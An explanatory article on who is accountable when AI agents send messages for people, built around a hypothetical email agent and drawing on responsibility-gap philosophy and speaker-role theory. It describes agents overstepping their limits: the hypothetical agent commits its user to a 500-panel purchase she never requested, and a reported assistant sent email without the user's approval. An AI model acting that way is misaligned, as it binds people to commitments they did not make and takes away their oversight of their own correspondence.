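# Unclear accountability for what AI agents communicate

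## What accountability means when an AI agent sends the message

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as email, a browser or a payment account. People and organisations now let agents write and send messages for them, often without approving each one. The recipient may be unable to tell whether a person or a program wrote the message, who asked for it, or who has to answer for it if it is false or harmful.

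Suppose Ana buys materials for a furniture company, which has given her an agent with access to her email account. Some weeks ago, she told the agent to keep the oak deliveries on schedule. The agent now promises a timber supplier, in an email signed with Ana's name, that the company will take 500 oak panels by the end of March. Ana has not seen the promise, but the supplier believes it and turns another buyer away.

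Ana is the user, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. Her company is the deployer, the organisation that put the agent into service. The developer built the underlying model or the agent software, which may well come from different firms. The supplier is the recipient, which means anyone who receives, reads or is affected by what an agent communicates. The roles can overlap. If Ana ran a one-woman workshop and had set up the agent herself, she would be both user and deployer.

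In the summer of 2026, the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton reported that Instinct, a personal AI assistant, had sent an email from her account without checking with her first. The email was innocuous, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*, but Stanton said it still broke her trust.

### Agents and autonomy

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and finds that it continues among the companies that sell agents today. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and tool use. The difference matters for messages because OpenAI's definition includes a person the agent acts for, while Anthropic's describes how the system works without specifying whom it works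 for.

Autonomy is how much an agent decides and does between one point of human involvement and the next. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it similarly, as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user. The paper treats autonomy as a choice developers make, separate from the agent's capability and tools. A very capable agent that must ask before every step therefore has less autonomy than one that can only use a calculator but runs all day unwatched. Ana's problem could only happen because the agent had both a tool that sends email and a setting that let it use the tool without asking.

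Engineers have classified automation by degree for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of underwater machines. Feng and colleagues use five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. For messages, four levels on such a scale cover most cases.

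| What the agent does | What Ana does | Nearest user role in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete: suggests the next words as she types | Accepts or rejects each suggestion, then sends | Operator |
| Drafted reply: writes a whole answer and waits | Reads it, perhaps edits it, then sends | Collaborator if she rewrites, approver if she only clicks |
| Standing instruction: answers a class of messages under a rule she set earlier | Handles the exceptions, or nothing | Approver or observer |
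| Self-initiated contact: writes to someone whom nobody asked it to contact | Gave it a broad goal at some point | Observer |

The match is weaker towards the bottom. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, and they grade how involved that user stays afterwards, but not how far a message has drifted from anything anyone requested. Ana's email falls somewhere between a standing instruction and self-initiated contact, because she gave a rule about deliveries and the agent went from that rule to making a purchase.

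Much everyday use belongs near the top of the table. In Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones*, 45% of AI users reported using it to help word their own emails, personal messages or social media posts. Changing one setting can be enough to move down the table. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's assistant Claude can now send, reply to and forward Gmail messages without the user's approval, if the user switches that on. The entry is machine-written, lists the feature as a possible hazard and mentions no actual incident.

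Keeping the approval step on is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Feng and colleagues worry that users who approve many actions stop paying attention to them, and that an agent told to ask before consequential actions may not recognise which ones are consequential. Ana's email could go out because she approved a batch of forty without reading it, or because the agent treated a commitment to buy as routine correspondence and didn't ask her.

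### Four senses of "responsible"

The question of who is responsible for the promise is ambiguous because "responsible" has several meanings, and people arguing about AI can easily shift from one to another. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in separating four of them.

Causal responsibility means only having been a cause of the outcome, which carries no blame in itself. Under Porter and colleagues' test, something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. The agent's output, Ana's instruction, the company's decision to leave approvals off, and the developer's design all meet this test.

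Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The agent has a task but no moral or legal duties, which on Porter and colleagues' account only people and institutions can bear. Ana may well have a duty to supervise the agent, but it could be a bad one. Porter and colleagues ask whether a duty is clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. If company policy says that Ana must check every outgoing email, and the agent sends three hundred a day, nobody could do that alongside a full-time job. The policy would mainly make Ana at fault for missing checks she had no time to do.

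Sometimes nobody has assigned the duty. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) describes a simulated crisis in which a mock company's agents went wrong. EqualAI, an AI governance organisation whose chief executive is Vogel, ran the exercise for senior executives. The mock company's vendor contracts did not specify who was accountable when an agent made a mistake, and its staff had assumed that someone was in charge of oversight without naming anyone. The exercise shows how easily a similar gap could open between Ana's employer and the developer, though it cannot show how common such gaps are in real companies.

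Liability is exposure to legal sanction, whether punishment or compensation. In common-law countries, a defendant is liable for negligence only if they owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, and the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty. Liability for breach of contract requires a contract, so it would matter a great deal to the supplier whether the email created one.

Porter and colleagues attribute moral responsibility for an outcome to someone if she was a cause of it, could practically have chosen not to be, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blaming her also requires that she fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. Ana was a cause, and she could have left the agent switched off. It is harder to say whether she could reasonably have foreseen that an instruction about delivery dates would lead to a promise of 500 panels. If nobody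 could have foreseen it, some philosophers would see a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

The four senses are loosely connected. Causation is necessary for both liability and moral responsibility, but sufficient for neither. So "the AI did it" can be true as a statement about causes without settling who is responsible in any other sense. Porter and colleagues rule out liability for AI systems because no legal system treats them as persons, and moral responsibility because they cannot choose not to act as they do. Other philosophers cite a lack of consciousness or understanding instead, but the dominant view is that AI systems are not morally responsible.

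With the agent excluded, blame can fall on the nearest human whether or not she deserves it. Porter and colleagues cite the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The driver had been negligent, but she alone was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures. A party that absorbs blame for a failure it had little power to prevent is called a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. Ana is an obvious candidate because her name is at the bottom of the email to the supplier, even though she was not overseeing the agent when it wrote it.

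### Answering to someone

All four senses concern what a person is responsible *for*, but accountability also needs someone to be responsible *to*. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of European governance, describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a "forum", Bovens's word for whoever is owed the account. The forum might be a superior, a parliament, a court or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

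The first forum here is the supplier. The supplier asks why the order never came, somebody has to give reasons, and the supplier can challenge and judge them. Bovens says consequences must also be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. The supplier may stop dealing with Ana's company, or may go to a court that can order the company to pay.

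This narrow definition excludes some things that look like accountability. Openness is not enough for Bovens, because it does not guarantee that anyone in particular will scrutinise what is disclosed. A footer reading "sent by an AI assistant" would be useful to the supplier but would not meet the definition. Neither would a reply from the agent, which may well explain fluently why it promised to take 500 panels but cannot be made to pay for them. In a later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates accountability as a mechanism, the relation just described, from accountability as a virtue, a good quality in the conduct of officials and organisations. Ana's company could be scrupulous and still leave the supplier with nobody to question.

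Discussions of AI accountability often start from a different problem, the "black box". The Carnegie Council's *AI accountability* defines the subject in terms of assigning bad outcomes to liable parties, and attributes much of the difficulty to systems whose workings their users cannot fully explain. That difficulty is real, but it is mostly not the supplier's problem. Explaining how the model arrived at the number 500 would not establish who is answerable for the promise. And if the company honoured the order, the supplier would have no reason to care how the model worked.

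The supplier's difficulty is closer to one that Bovens finds in government. Bovens remarks that it is usually clear who has to give the account among ordinary citizens, but often unclear in public organisations, because so many people handle a policy that outsiders cannot work out who contributed what. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. Agents bring it into ordinary correspondence, because an email sent in Ana's name may no longer have been written by her alone.

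One remedy Bovens describes is to treat the whole organisation as the actor and let it sort out internally who did what. The supplier can try that, and much of the time it will probably be enough. It helps less if the company replies that neither Ana nor her software had authority to order 500 panels, and it doesn't help at all if the address turns out not to belong to a company.

### Three questions about a message

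Opacity of accountability is the condition in which those affected cannot tell who must answer for an output, even if someone must. It is therefore different from a responsibility gap. A court might have no trouble finding Ana's company liable two years later, and the supplier would still have been in the dark on the morning the email arrived. For any given message, the opacity comes down to three questions:

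1. What produced the message: a person, an agent, or some mixture of the two?
2. Whose instruction lay behind it?
3. Who must answer for it?

A recipient can know that an agent wrote a message without knowing who is accountable for it, and vice versa. The supplier can learn from the footer that an agent produced the email, but not whether Ana wanted the panels. If Ana had dictated the promise word for word, an agent would still have sent it, but the promise would clearly be hers. A company could also declare that it answers for everything sent from its addresses. The supplier would then know whom to pursue without knowing what wrote the email or at whose request.

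The more autonomy an agent has, the harder it is to say whether anyone instructed it to send a message. With autocomplete, Ana accepts the words one suggestion at a time, so there is hardly a gap between instruction and message. With a drafted reply, her decision to send stands in for an instruction, provided she read the draft. A standing instruction is general and may be weeks old. Ana told the agent to keep deliveries on schedule, so in one sense the email carries out her instruction, but she never told anyone to buy anything. When the agent initiates contact itself, the closest thing to an instruction may be a broad goal and whatever the deployer and developer built into the agent's configuration. Feng and colleagues also allow an agent's user to be another agent, so the email might come from a mail agent acting on a request from a scheduling agent, which got its goal from Ana.

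The email may not show any of this. Researchers use the term delegation legibility for how far others can tell whether an agent acted on a request, on a standing instruction or on its own initiative. Even the user may not be sure what she delegated. Stanton had authorised something by connecting her account to Instinct, but she evidently did not think she had authorised it to send that email. Vogel writes that people have yet to settle "what authorization means when the party acting is software".

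All three questions come up more often as agents spread. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that in McKinsey's annual survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said their organisations were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed flat at 22%. The 1,719 respondents were describing their own employers, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) warns against reading the survey as a count of all firms. Respondents most often reported agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, so the figures are better evidence of the spread of agents in general than of agents that write to suppliers.

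Users also loosen their supervision as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks for approval of each action. Newer users approve all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be a sensible way to supervise programming, where a user can usually undo a bad edit, but it works badly for email because users can't step in once a message has been sent.

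Actions of that kind are still a small part of what agents do. Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls, the single actions that agents take through software, from customers who build on its models. Its own model classified 0.8% of them, about 8,000, as irreversible, and the company's example is sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so the share could be quite different among agents that handle correspondence.

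Once the supplier knows that many of its customers use agents, it has reason to doubt even an email that Ana typed herself.

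## Philosophical arguments over whether responsibility gaps exist

Suppose Ana's company tells the supplier everything, including the instruction behind the email. An agent wrote the promise, Ana never asked for it, and the company had turned off approvals after months without trouble. It may still be unclear whether anyone deserves blame for the lost sale. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether machines like this create responsibility gaps. They disagree about what responsibility requires and what it is for.

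### The argument from control

The term "responsibility gap" comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The operating manual, which for a candle is just common knowledge, separates the two cases. By specifying what the machine will do, the manufacturer transfers control, and with it responsibility, to the operator.

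Learning machines upset this arrangement, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. A learning machine changes its own behaviour while in use, in response to surroundings that nobody can fully specify in advance.
3. So there are some actions of the machine that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could predict or control.
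4. So neither of them is responsible for those actions.
5. There is no other candidate, so nobody is responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and the firm loses a lot of money. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will fall in the long run, but could not have predicted this wait. The wait is also not a programming mistake in the usual sense, because the lift learns by trial and error and its designer has to permit errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

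Premise 3 could be true of Ana's email agent even if premise 2 is not. The developer usually finishes training the underlying model before release, so the agent doesn't rewrite its own rules as the lift does. But what it does next depends on what arrives in Ana's inbox, and nobody can specify that in advance either.

The step from 3 to 4 looks weaker. Anyone could have predicted that an unsupervised agent with an email account would sooner or later promise something it shouldn't, though nobody could have predicted a promise of 500 oak panels. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote, because a statistic about how well lifts usually perform is no guarantee against a particular error. That seems too quick, since a drunk driver who knows the risk is blameworthy even though he doesn't know whom he will hit. In another footnote Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible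 for *selling* risky lifts without a proper warning, which he treats as a separate matter. The supplier's responsibility could easily depend on that matter.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. He asked whether the designers, the commanding officer or the machine should answer when such a weapon does something that would normally be a war crime. The designers built the weapon to make its own choices, so they didn't choose its target, and nobody can punish the machine. Sparrow accepts that armies could insist on holding the officer responsible, but they would then sometimes blame officers for actions entirely outside their control (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

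Sparrow adds a moral premise, that someone must be able to answer for unjust killing in war. He therefore concludes against using the weapons, while Matthias expects society to keep its machines. The premise is plausible for war crimes but much less plausible for a commercial loss over oak panels, because people accept many commercial losses that are nobody's fault.

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that armies already divide responsibility through the chain of command. Ana's company has a looser version of this, since she has a manager and somebody decided to buy the software.

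### Many hands

Responsibility gaps can arise even without an unpredictable machine. In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands, already familiar from government, to computing. She listed it as one of four barriers to accountability, along with the acceptance of bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and software firms' practice of claiming ownership of a program while disclaiming liability for it.

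At least five parties could have contributed to Ana's email. One firm trained the model and another built the agent. The company's IT manager connected the mailbox and left approvals off. A colleague kept a stock list that wrongly showed a shortage of oak in March, and Ana typed the instruction. It may be that none of them did anything very wrong, and that every contribution was necessary for the promise to go out.

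*Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) adds a problem of "many things". A technical system has many interacting parts, often made years apart and for other purposes, and it may be unclear whether the AI was the part that failed. In Ana's case, the fault may have been in the stock list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* likewise notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to explain afterwards what went wrong.

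The term "many hands" covers two different problems. When many people contribute to a harm, each may have done too little wrong to deserve much blame. Or one of them may deserve a great deal of blame, but nobody can find out which one. Gap theorists need cases of the first kind to support their argument, though much of the frustration with many hands in practice comes from the second.

### Four gaps, and which of them a message can open

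In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) criticize the debate for treating responsibility as a single thing. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility, and a gap can arise in one without arising in the others.

Culpability is blameworthiness for wrongdoing, and it depends on intention, knowledge or control. A culpability gap, the kind Matthias had in mind, arises when everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. A message can create one if it does damage, as Ana's did when the supplier turned another buyer away. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think such gaps matter because people who can count on an excuse have less reason to take care, victims are less likely to get compensation, and people lose a proper target for their resentment.

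Moral accountability is the everyday practice of explaining your actions when someone asks about them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example of a gap is a doctor who cannot explain to a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that an AI system helped her make. This is the easiest gap for a message to open, because nobody has to be harmed. If the supplier rings to ask why the panels have to arrive by March, Ana can't say, although her name is on the request. She could read out the agent's log, but she would be reporting what the software produced rather than giving her own reasons.

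Public accountability, in Bovens's sense, is the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to a forum. A furniture company has no such duty to a timber supplier, but when a benefits office's AI agent tells a claimant that her payments will stop, that message alone can create a public accountability gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how automation moves discretion from caseworkers, whom citizens could meet, to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors. They cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors in US welfare systems who could not or would not explain their software's failures.

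Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals. A gap arises when people don't know they have this duty, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. One example is a technology manager who sincerely believes that her product's effect on privacy is not her concern. The gap exists before anyone sends a message, so a message can expose it but not create it. The supplier's complaint may prompt people at Ana's company to ask for the first time whose job it was to decide what the agent could commit the firm to.

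A remedy for one gap may leave the others open. If the company pays the supplier, Ana still can't explain the promise. A developer could make the model perfectly transparent, but the explanation may still come too late to prevent the harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that transparency isn't always necessary for culpability. A commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon is culpable when it kills civilians, even if nobody can explain its behaviour. This is a problem for Matthias's argument, because it makes known unpredictability a reason to blame someone.

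### The case against the gap

*Responsibility gaps*, an overview by Da Silva (2024), defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that people can bear in a case according to leading theories and the responsibility that someone should bear according to strong intuitions. A sceptic can therefore argue that gap theorists have overlooked some responsibility or that they demand too much of it. Kiener illustrates the second argument in *AI and Responsibility* by pointing out that people don't call it a gap when nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets.

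In "Technologically blurred accountability?", a chapter of *Moral Agency and the Politics of Responsibility* (edited by Ulbert, Finkenbusch and colleagues), Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer deny that technology has made everyday ideas about responsibility inadequate. They sort the arguments for gaps into two kinds. Causal arguments hold that technology involves people in outcomes in ways that ordinary concepts can't handle, while epistemic arguments hold that it demands more knowledge than people can have. They conclude that causal arguments fail to establish genuine gaps, whether the case involves many hands, nudging or autonomous agents.

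They argue that an unusual chain of causes does not mean no one is responsible, and this seems right. People have always acted through employees, animals and slow-burning fuses. Using an agent to deal with the supplier does not excuse Ana, just as sending a careless assistant would not. The epistemic argument is stronger, because an assistant's mistakes are at least of a familiar kind, while an agent's may not be.

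In a 2019 paper on killer robots, Johannes Himmelreich disputed premise 3, the claim that nobody has control. He argued that Sparrow wrongly assumes commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. Ana also had a modest kind of command, since she could have narrowed the instruction, asked for approvals or not used the agent. But this let her control whether the agent sent promises at all, not whether it sent this one. Himmelreich's reply works best when blame for the general decision is enough.

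According to *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023), Ezio Di Nucci goes further and holds that whoever delegates a task remains responsible for it. On this view, if a hospital uses software to run a weighted lottery for scarce resources, the staff are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a weighted dartboard.

Lang and colleagues answer with the case of a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant but defers to an AI system that has a better record than his and is confident the tumour is benign. The patient dies. The radiologist was weighing his judgement against one he had good reason to trust more, not offloading the execution of a choice he had already made, so it seems unfair to make him bear all the blame. Ana's instruction falls between the dartboard case and the radiologist's. If the agent had moved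 a delivery from Tuesday to Wednesday, it would have been carrying out her decision, but nobody had decided to buy 500 panels.

Even so, ignorance excuses people only if it is not their own fault. Lang and colleagues use Holly Smith's term "benighting act" for a culpable act that worsens a person's own ability to know. They count adopting an opaque AI system as one, and hold hospitals responsible for putting themselves in that position, though not for the system's particular outputs. The argument is easier to make against a company that switches off approvals for its email agent, keeps no record of outgoing mail and then claims it did not know what the agent was promising, because those choices caused its ignorance.

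Daniel Tigard rejects the narrow picture of responsibility in premise 1. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he treats moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new kinds of technology. Someone can demand an explanation, an apology or a change of conduct even when blame would be out of place. This is persuasive, since the supplier can want an apology from Ana without thinking her guilty. But a gap theorist can accept all of it, because Matthias's argument concerned the kind of responsibility that requires control, which other kinds do not restore.

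Peter Königs thinks that autonomous machines may well create responsibility gaps, but that these need not be a problem. In Ana's case, if the company pays for the lost sale and fixes the agent, it is hard to see what the supplier still lacks. Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that a responsibility gap is undesirable by definition, and that a gap nobody minds makes as little sense as a calamity that bothers no one. This shows at most that Königs should use another word. He could still ask why an absence of responsibility is bad.

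A better reply is that insurance and liability cannot do everything blame does. Insurance can supply compensation and liability can supply some of the incentive to take care, but neither gives the victim a proper target for resentment. Whether this is a real loss depends on how central such feelings are to responsibility, which is why Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, see the whole dispute as an older one about "reactive attitudes" such as resentment and gratitude. Himmelreich and Köhler would approach the problem as conceptual engineering, asking what concept of responsibility people ought to use as well as what the existing one implies.

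Other sceptics appeal to standards of care. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anybody being culpable, and that society accepts this if engineers took all reasonable precautions. The same could apply to AI, provided that the tolerance for failure is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes someone can set such a standard for AI, which is the point in dispute, and that leaving it to engineers invites them to excuse themselves. The objection has some force for email agents, because companies have had only a few years to work out when an agent may promise things, whereas bridge builders have had centuries to develop their standards of care.

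Together, the denials leave room for a small gap. It arises only when the harm is of a kind that a careful person would not have foreseen and the people involved were careful. The promise of 500 panels probably meets neither condition, because unauthorised commitments are one of the more obvious risks of letting software write to suppliers, and the company had removed the step that would have caught this one.

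### No one to blame, or no one to find

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the existing concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two others. "Epistemic responsibility gaps" concern not knowing whom to blame, which is what many complaints about responsibility gaps are really about. "Control misalignments" concern misplaced control.

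Two versions of the oak order show why the difference matters. In the first, the promise comes from an untraceable address. Someone deployed the agent without any limits and deserves all the blame, but the supplier cannot find out who it was. In the second, the company opens its records, which show that Ana, her manager and both software firms took every reasonable precaution. The supplier can identify everyone involved, but none of them is to blame.

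Better records, disclosure and identification would help in the case of the untraceable address. In the case of the careful company, they would only confirm that nobody is to blame, and someone would still have to decide who bears the supplier's loss. Matthias mentions insurance and taxation as ways society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents. A rule that companies must pay for whatever their agents promise would settle the careful company's case, but it wouldn't help when nobody can identify the sender.

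A person or firm can also take responsibility voluntarily. Lang and colleagues propose that the parties involved in medical AI do this for things they are not strictly to blame for, and divide the responsibility among themselves. Developers would take on anticipating errors and preventing their recurrence, while hospitals would explain decisions to patients and answer for past harm. Lang and colleagues are cautious about extending this beyond medicine, and think it most likely to work where organisational structures are clear. A furniture company has enough structure to promise to take responsibility for its agent's emails. The promise is most useful if made before anything goes wrong, because afterwards every firm has a reason to wait and see whether another will volunteer.

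Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour designing for "meaningful human control". One condition for this, called "tracing", is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, accepts that others may rightly hold her to account for it, and has the capacity to do what the role demands. Ana's company would need to find someone who knows what the agent can promise and has the authority to stop it. Naming Ana as the responsible person while the IT manager controls the settings would not be enough.

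### Answering to the people affected

Coeckelbergh argues that moral responsibility, like accountability, is owed to someone. He calls this person the "patient", someone who is affected by the action and can reasonably demand reasons for it. A judge who relies on an AI system's risk score and cannot say why she extended a sentence doesn't fully know what she is doing, and she also fails the prisoner, whom she owes an explanation.

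Coeckelbergh therefore argues that people have the duty to explain, and that explainable software is useful because it helps them give an answer. The explanation should select what the other person wants and needs to know. It doesn't have to be a complete causal history, which people don't usually give one another. In the supplier's case, somebody would have to say whether the company wants the panels, how the mistake happened and what the company will do about it.

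Kiener builds a theory on a similar idea and concludes that responsibility is abundant rather than missing. He holds that a person is answerable for a harm, even if she wasn't at fault, when she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type. His model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous to shrug and drive on. The parents may ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and it wasn't enough.

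On this account, Ana owes the supplier an answer because her instruction contributed to the promise, and people who send business email through software plausibly have a duty to guard against false commitments. The same goes for the IT manager, and perhaps for people at both software firms. Kiener thinks this abundance of responsibility creates its own dilemma, since it is impractical to hold everyone answerable and arbitrary to single out a few.

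Critics will say that answerability without fault is not real moral responsibility. David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect his judgement. Kiener concedes that he has no conclusive argument, only what he takes to be the best explanation of what people owe each other after an accident. He also assumes, with little argument, that everyone who helps develop or use an AI system shares a duty to guard against its characteristic harms. This assumption is more plausible for the person who sets an agent's permissions than for an engineer who worked on the model two years earlier.

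Still, Kiener's theory fits messages better than the argument about control does. After the mistake, the supplier mostly wants an answer. It can get one without proving that anyone was at fault, but it has to know whom to ask.

### Scapegoats and excuses

In 2016, Danaher described a "retribution gap", a mismatch between the human desire to punish and the lack of anyone who deserves punishment for what a robot did. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take from him the warning that this desire may lead people to look for a scapegoat. Experiments have since tested how much people want to punish in such cases. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses the military version of the problem, the objection that after an atrocity there would be "no appropriate subject of punishment".

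Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how blame often falls on the nearest human operator, which protects the technological system much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and they suddenly had to take control in an emergency.

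Ana would be in this position if her company disciplined her for the oak promise and left the agent's settings unchanged. The reverse can also happen, with people blaming the AI for a message when they would otherwise have blamed the sender.

Powerful people can use that reversal deliberately. Alan Rubel and colleagues call this "agency laundering", which Lang and colleagues describe as offloading the labour of a decision already made and then claiming a clean conscience. Suppose Ana's company wants timber reserved but doesn't want to pay for it. It lets the agent make generous promises, keeps the ones that turn out to be convenient and disowns the rest as software errors. Somebody chose this policy and benefits from it, so there is no responsibility gap, although the company has made it look as though there is one.

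Responsibility is easier to launder through a machine than through a human subordinate. In an example from the Blog of the APA (2023), an applicant who deals with a financial adviser can hold both the adviser and the institution to account, while one who deals with a computer system can't ask it for its reasons. An article on AIhub warns that blaming a failure on a system's "autonomous nature" draws scrutiny away from the people who trained it, set its permissions and chose to deploy it. Coeckelbergh finds the same interests in the story of Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist and misogynistic comments on Twitter in 2016. He cites Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues, who assign most of the responsibility to the bot's designers, its developers and those who decided to release it, and argue that media coverage served Microsoft's interests.

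The supplier can't tell a company that launders responsibility through its agent from an honest company whose agent is faulty, because both say the software made a mistake. This is a practical reason to be wary of the word "gap". If a company can claim that nobody was responsible without showing who chose the settings and what they knew, it can use the philosophers' argument as an excuse even where the argument doesn't apply.

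### Would it help to make the agent a person?

Another proposal is to let the agent itself bear some of the responsibility. A 2017 European Parliament resolution raised the possibility of "electronic personhood" for robots. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) defends a version of the idea that doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can assign separately, as needed. For example, a society could make an AI agent subject to sanctions without letting it vote.

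Leibo and colleagues' strongest example is an agent with no owner, such as a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its creator dies. If it then harms somebody, no responsible person can be found. They compare the agent to a ship. Maritime law lets a court arrest a vessel and sell it to satisfy a claim, because the owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, and nobody has to think the ship is conscious for this to work. In the same way, a court might seize an agent's operating funds or order its software to be stopped. This requires the agent to be "addressable", with a stable identity, such as an entry in a register or a cryptographic address, through which others can find and sanction it.

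Santoni de Sio and Mecacci regard electronic personhood as a possible case of "legal solutionism", the belief that a new legal instrument can solve a social and moral problem by itself. Deciding who pays for an accident does not determine who is responsible for it or how to prevent the next one, and it may draw attention away from the people who could prevent it. Joanna Bryson and colleagues criticised electronic personhood in 2017, fearing that people would use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability.

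The two sides are partly talking about different agents. An ownerless program might leave a victim with nobody to sue, in which case a defendant with some money is better than none. But Ana's agent has a company behind it. Making that agent a legal person would give the supplier a new defendant and let the company redirect complaints to the agent.

The comparison with ships also depends on the ship being valuable. Arresting it gives the owner a strong reason to appear in court, and selling it can pay the claimant. Most email agents cost almost nothing to replace. Unless the law also required the agent to hold funds or insurance, the supplier could win its case against the agent and recover nothing for the panels, and the company could set up another agent the same day.

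## Theories of speech: whose statement is an agent's message?

Holding someone to a promise is different from blaming them for a harm. The supplier could accept that everybody at Ana's company was careful and still complain, "You told me you would take the panels." Whether the complaint is fair depends on whose statement the email was.

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) divided the speaker into three roles. The animator produces the words and the author chooses them. The EMCA Wiki, a reference site on conversation analysis, defines the principal as the person whose ideas, beliefs or sentiments the words express. One person usually fills all three roles. *Participation* (Goodwin, 2004) gives the example of a press secretary reading out a statement, where the author may be a speechwriter and the principal is the head of state.

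Goodwin defines the principal a little differently, as the party who is socially responsible for the words. For a head of state, both definitions identify the same person. They can give different results for an agent's email, because it may express a position that nobody holds and still come from a company that has to answer for it.

People also split the roles for their own purposes. *Interactive Footing* (2007) describes a woman who retells something her husband said and holds him accountable for it, though she is the one speaking. When Martin Bashir interviewed Diana, Princess of Wales, he presented sensitive points as things that newspapers had suggested, which gave him what Open University course material calls "attributional distance". A company that blames its AI assistant for a figure in an email gets some of the same distance.

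### Three versions of the oak email

Theories about whose statement this is are easier to compare if the email stays the same and only its history changes. Suppose it reads, "We will run out of oak in March, so we'll take 500 panels by the end of the month." The shortage isn't real, because a colleague's stock list is wrong. The email could have come about in three ways:

- **Approved draft:** The agent writes the email and waits. Ana reads it and presses send.
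- **Standing instruction:** In January, Ana told the agent to reorder oak whenever stock ran low, but gave no quantity. The agent sends the email under that rule.
- **Unprompted email:** Ana only told the agent to keep deliveries on schedule. The agent settles on an order as the way to do this and writes to the supplier.

| Version | Animator | Author | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved draft | Ana, who presses send | The agent | Ana, on the company's behalf |
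| Standing instruction | The agent | The agent | The company for the reorder, but nobody clearly for the figure of 500 |
| Unprompted email | The agent | The agent | Unclear |

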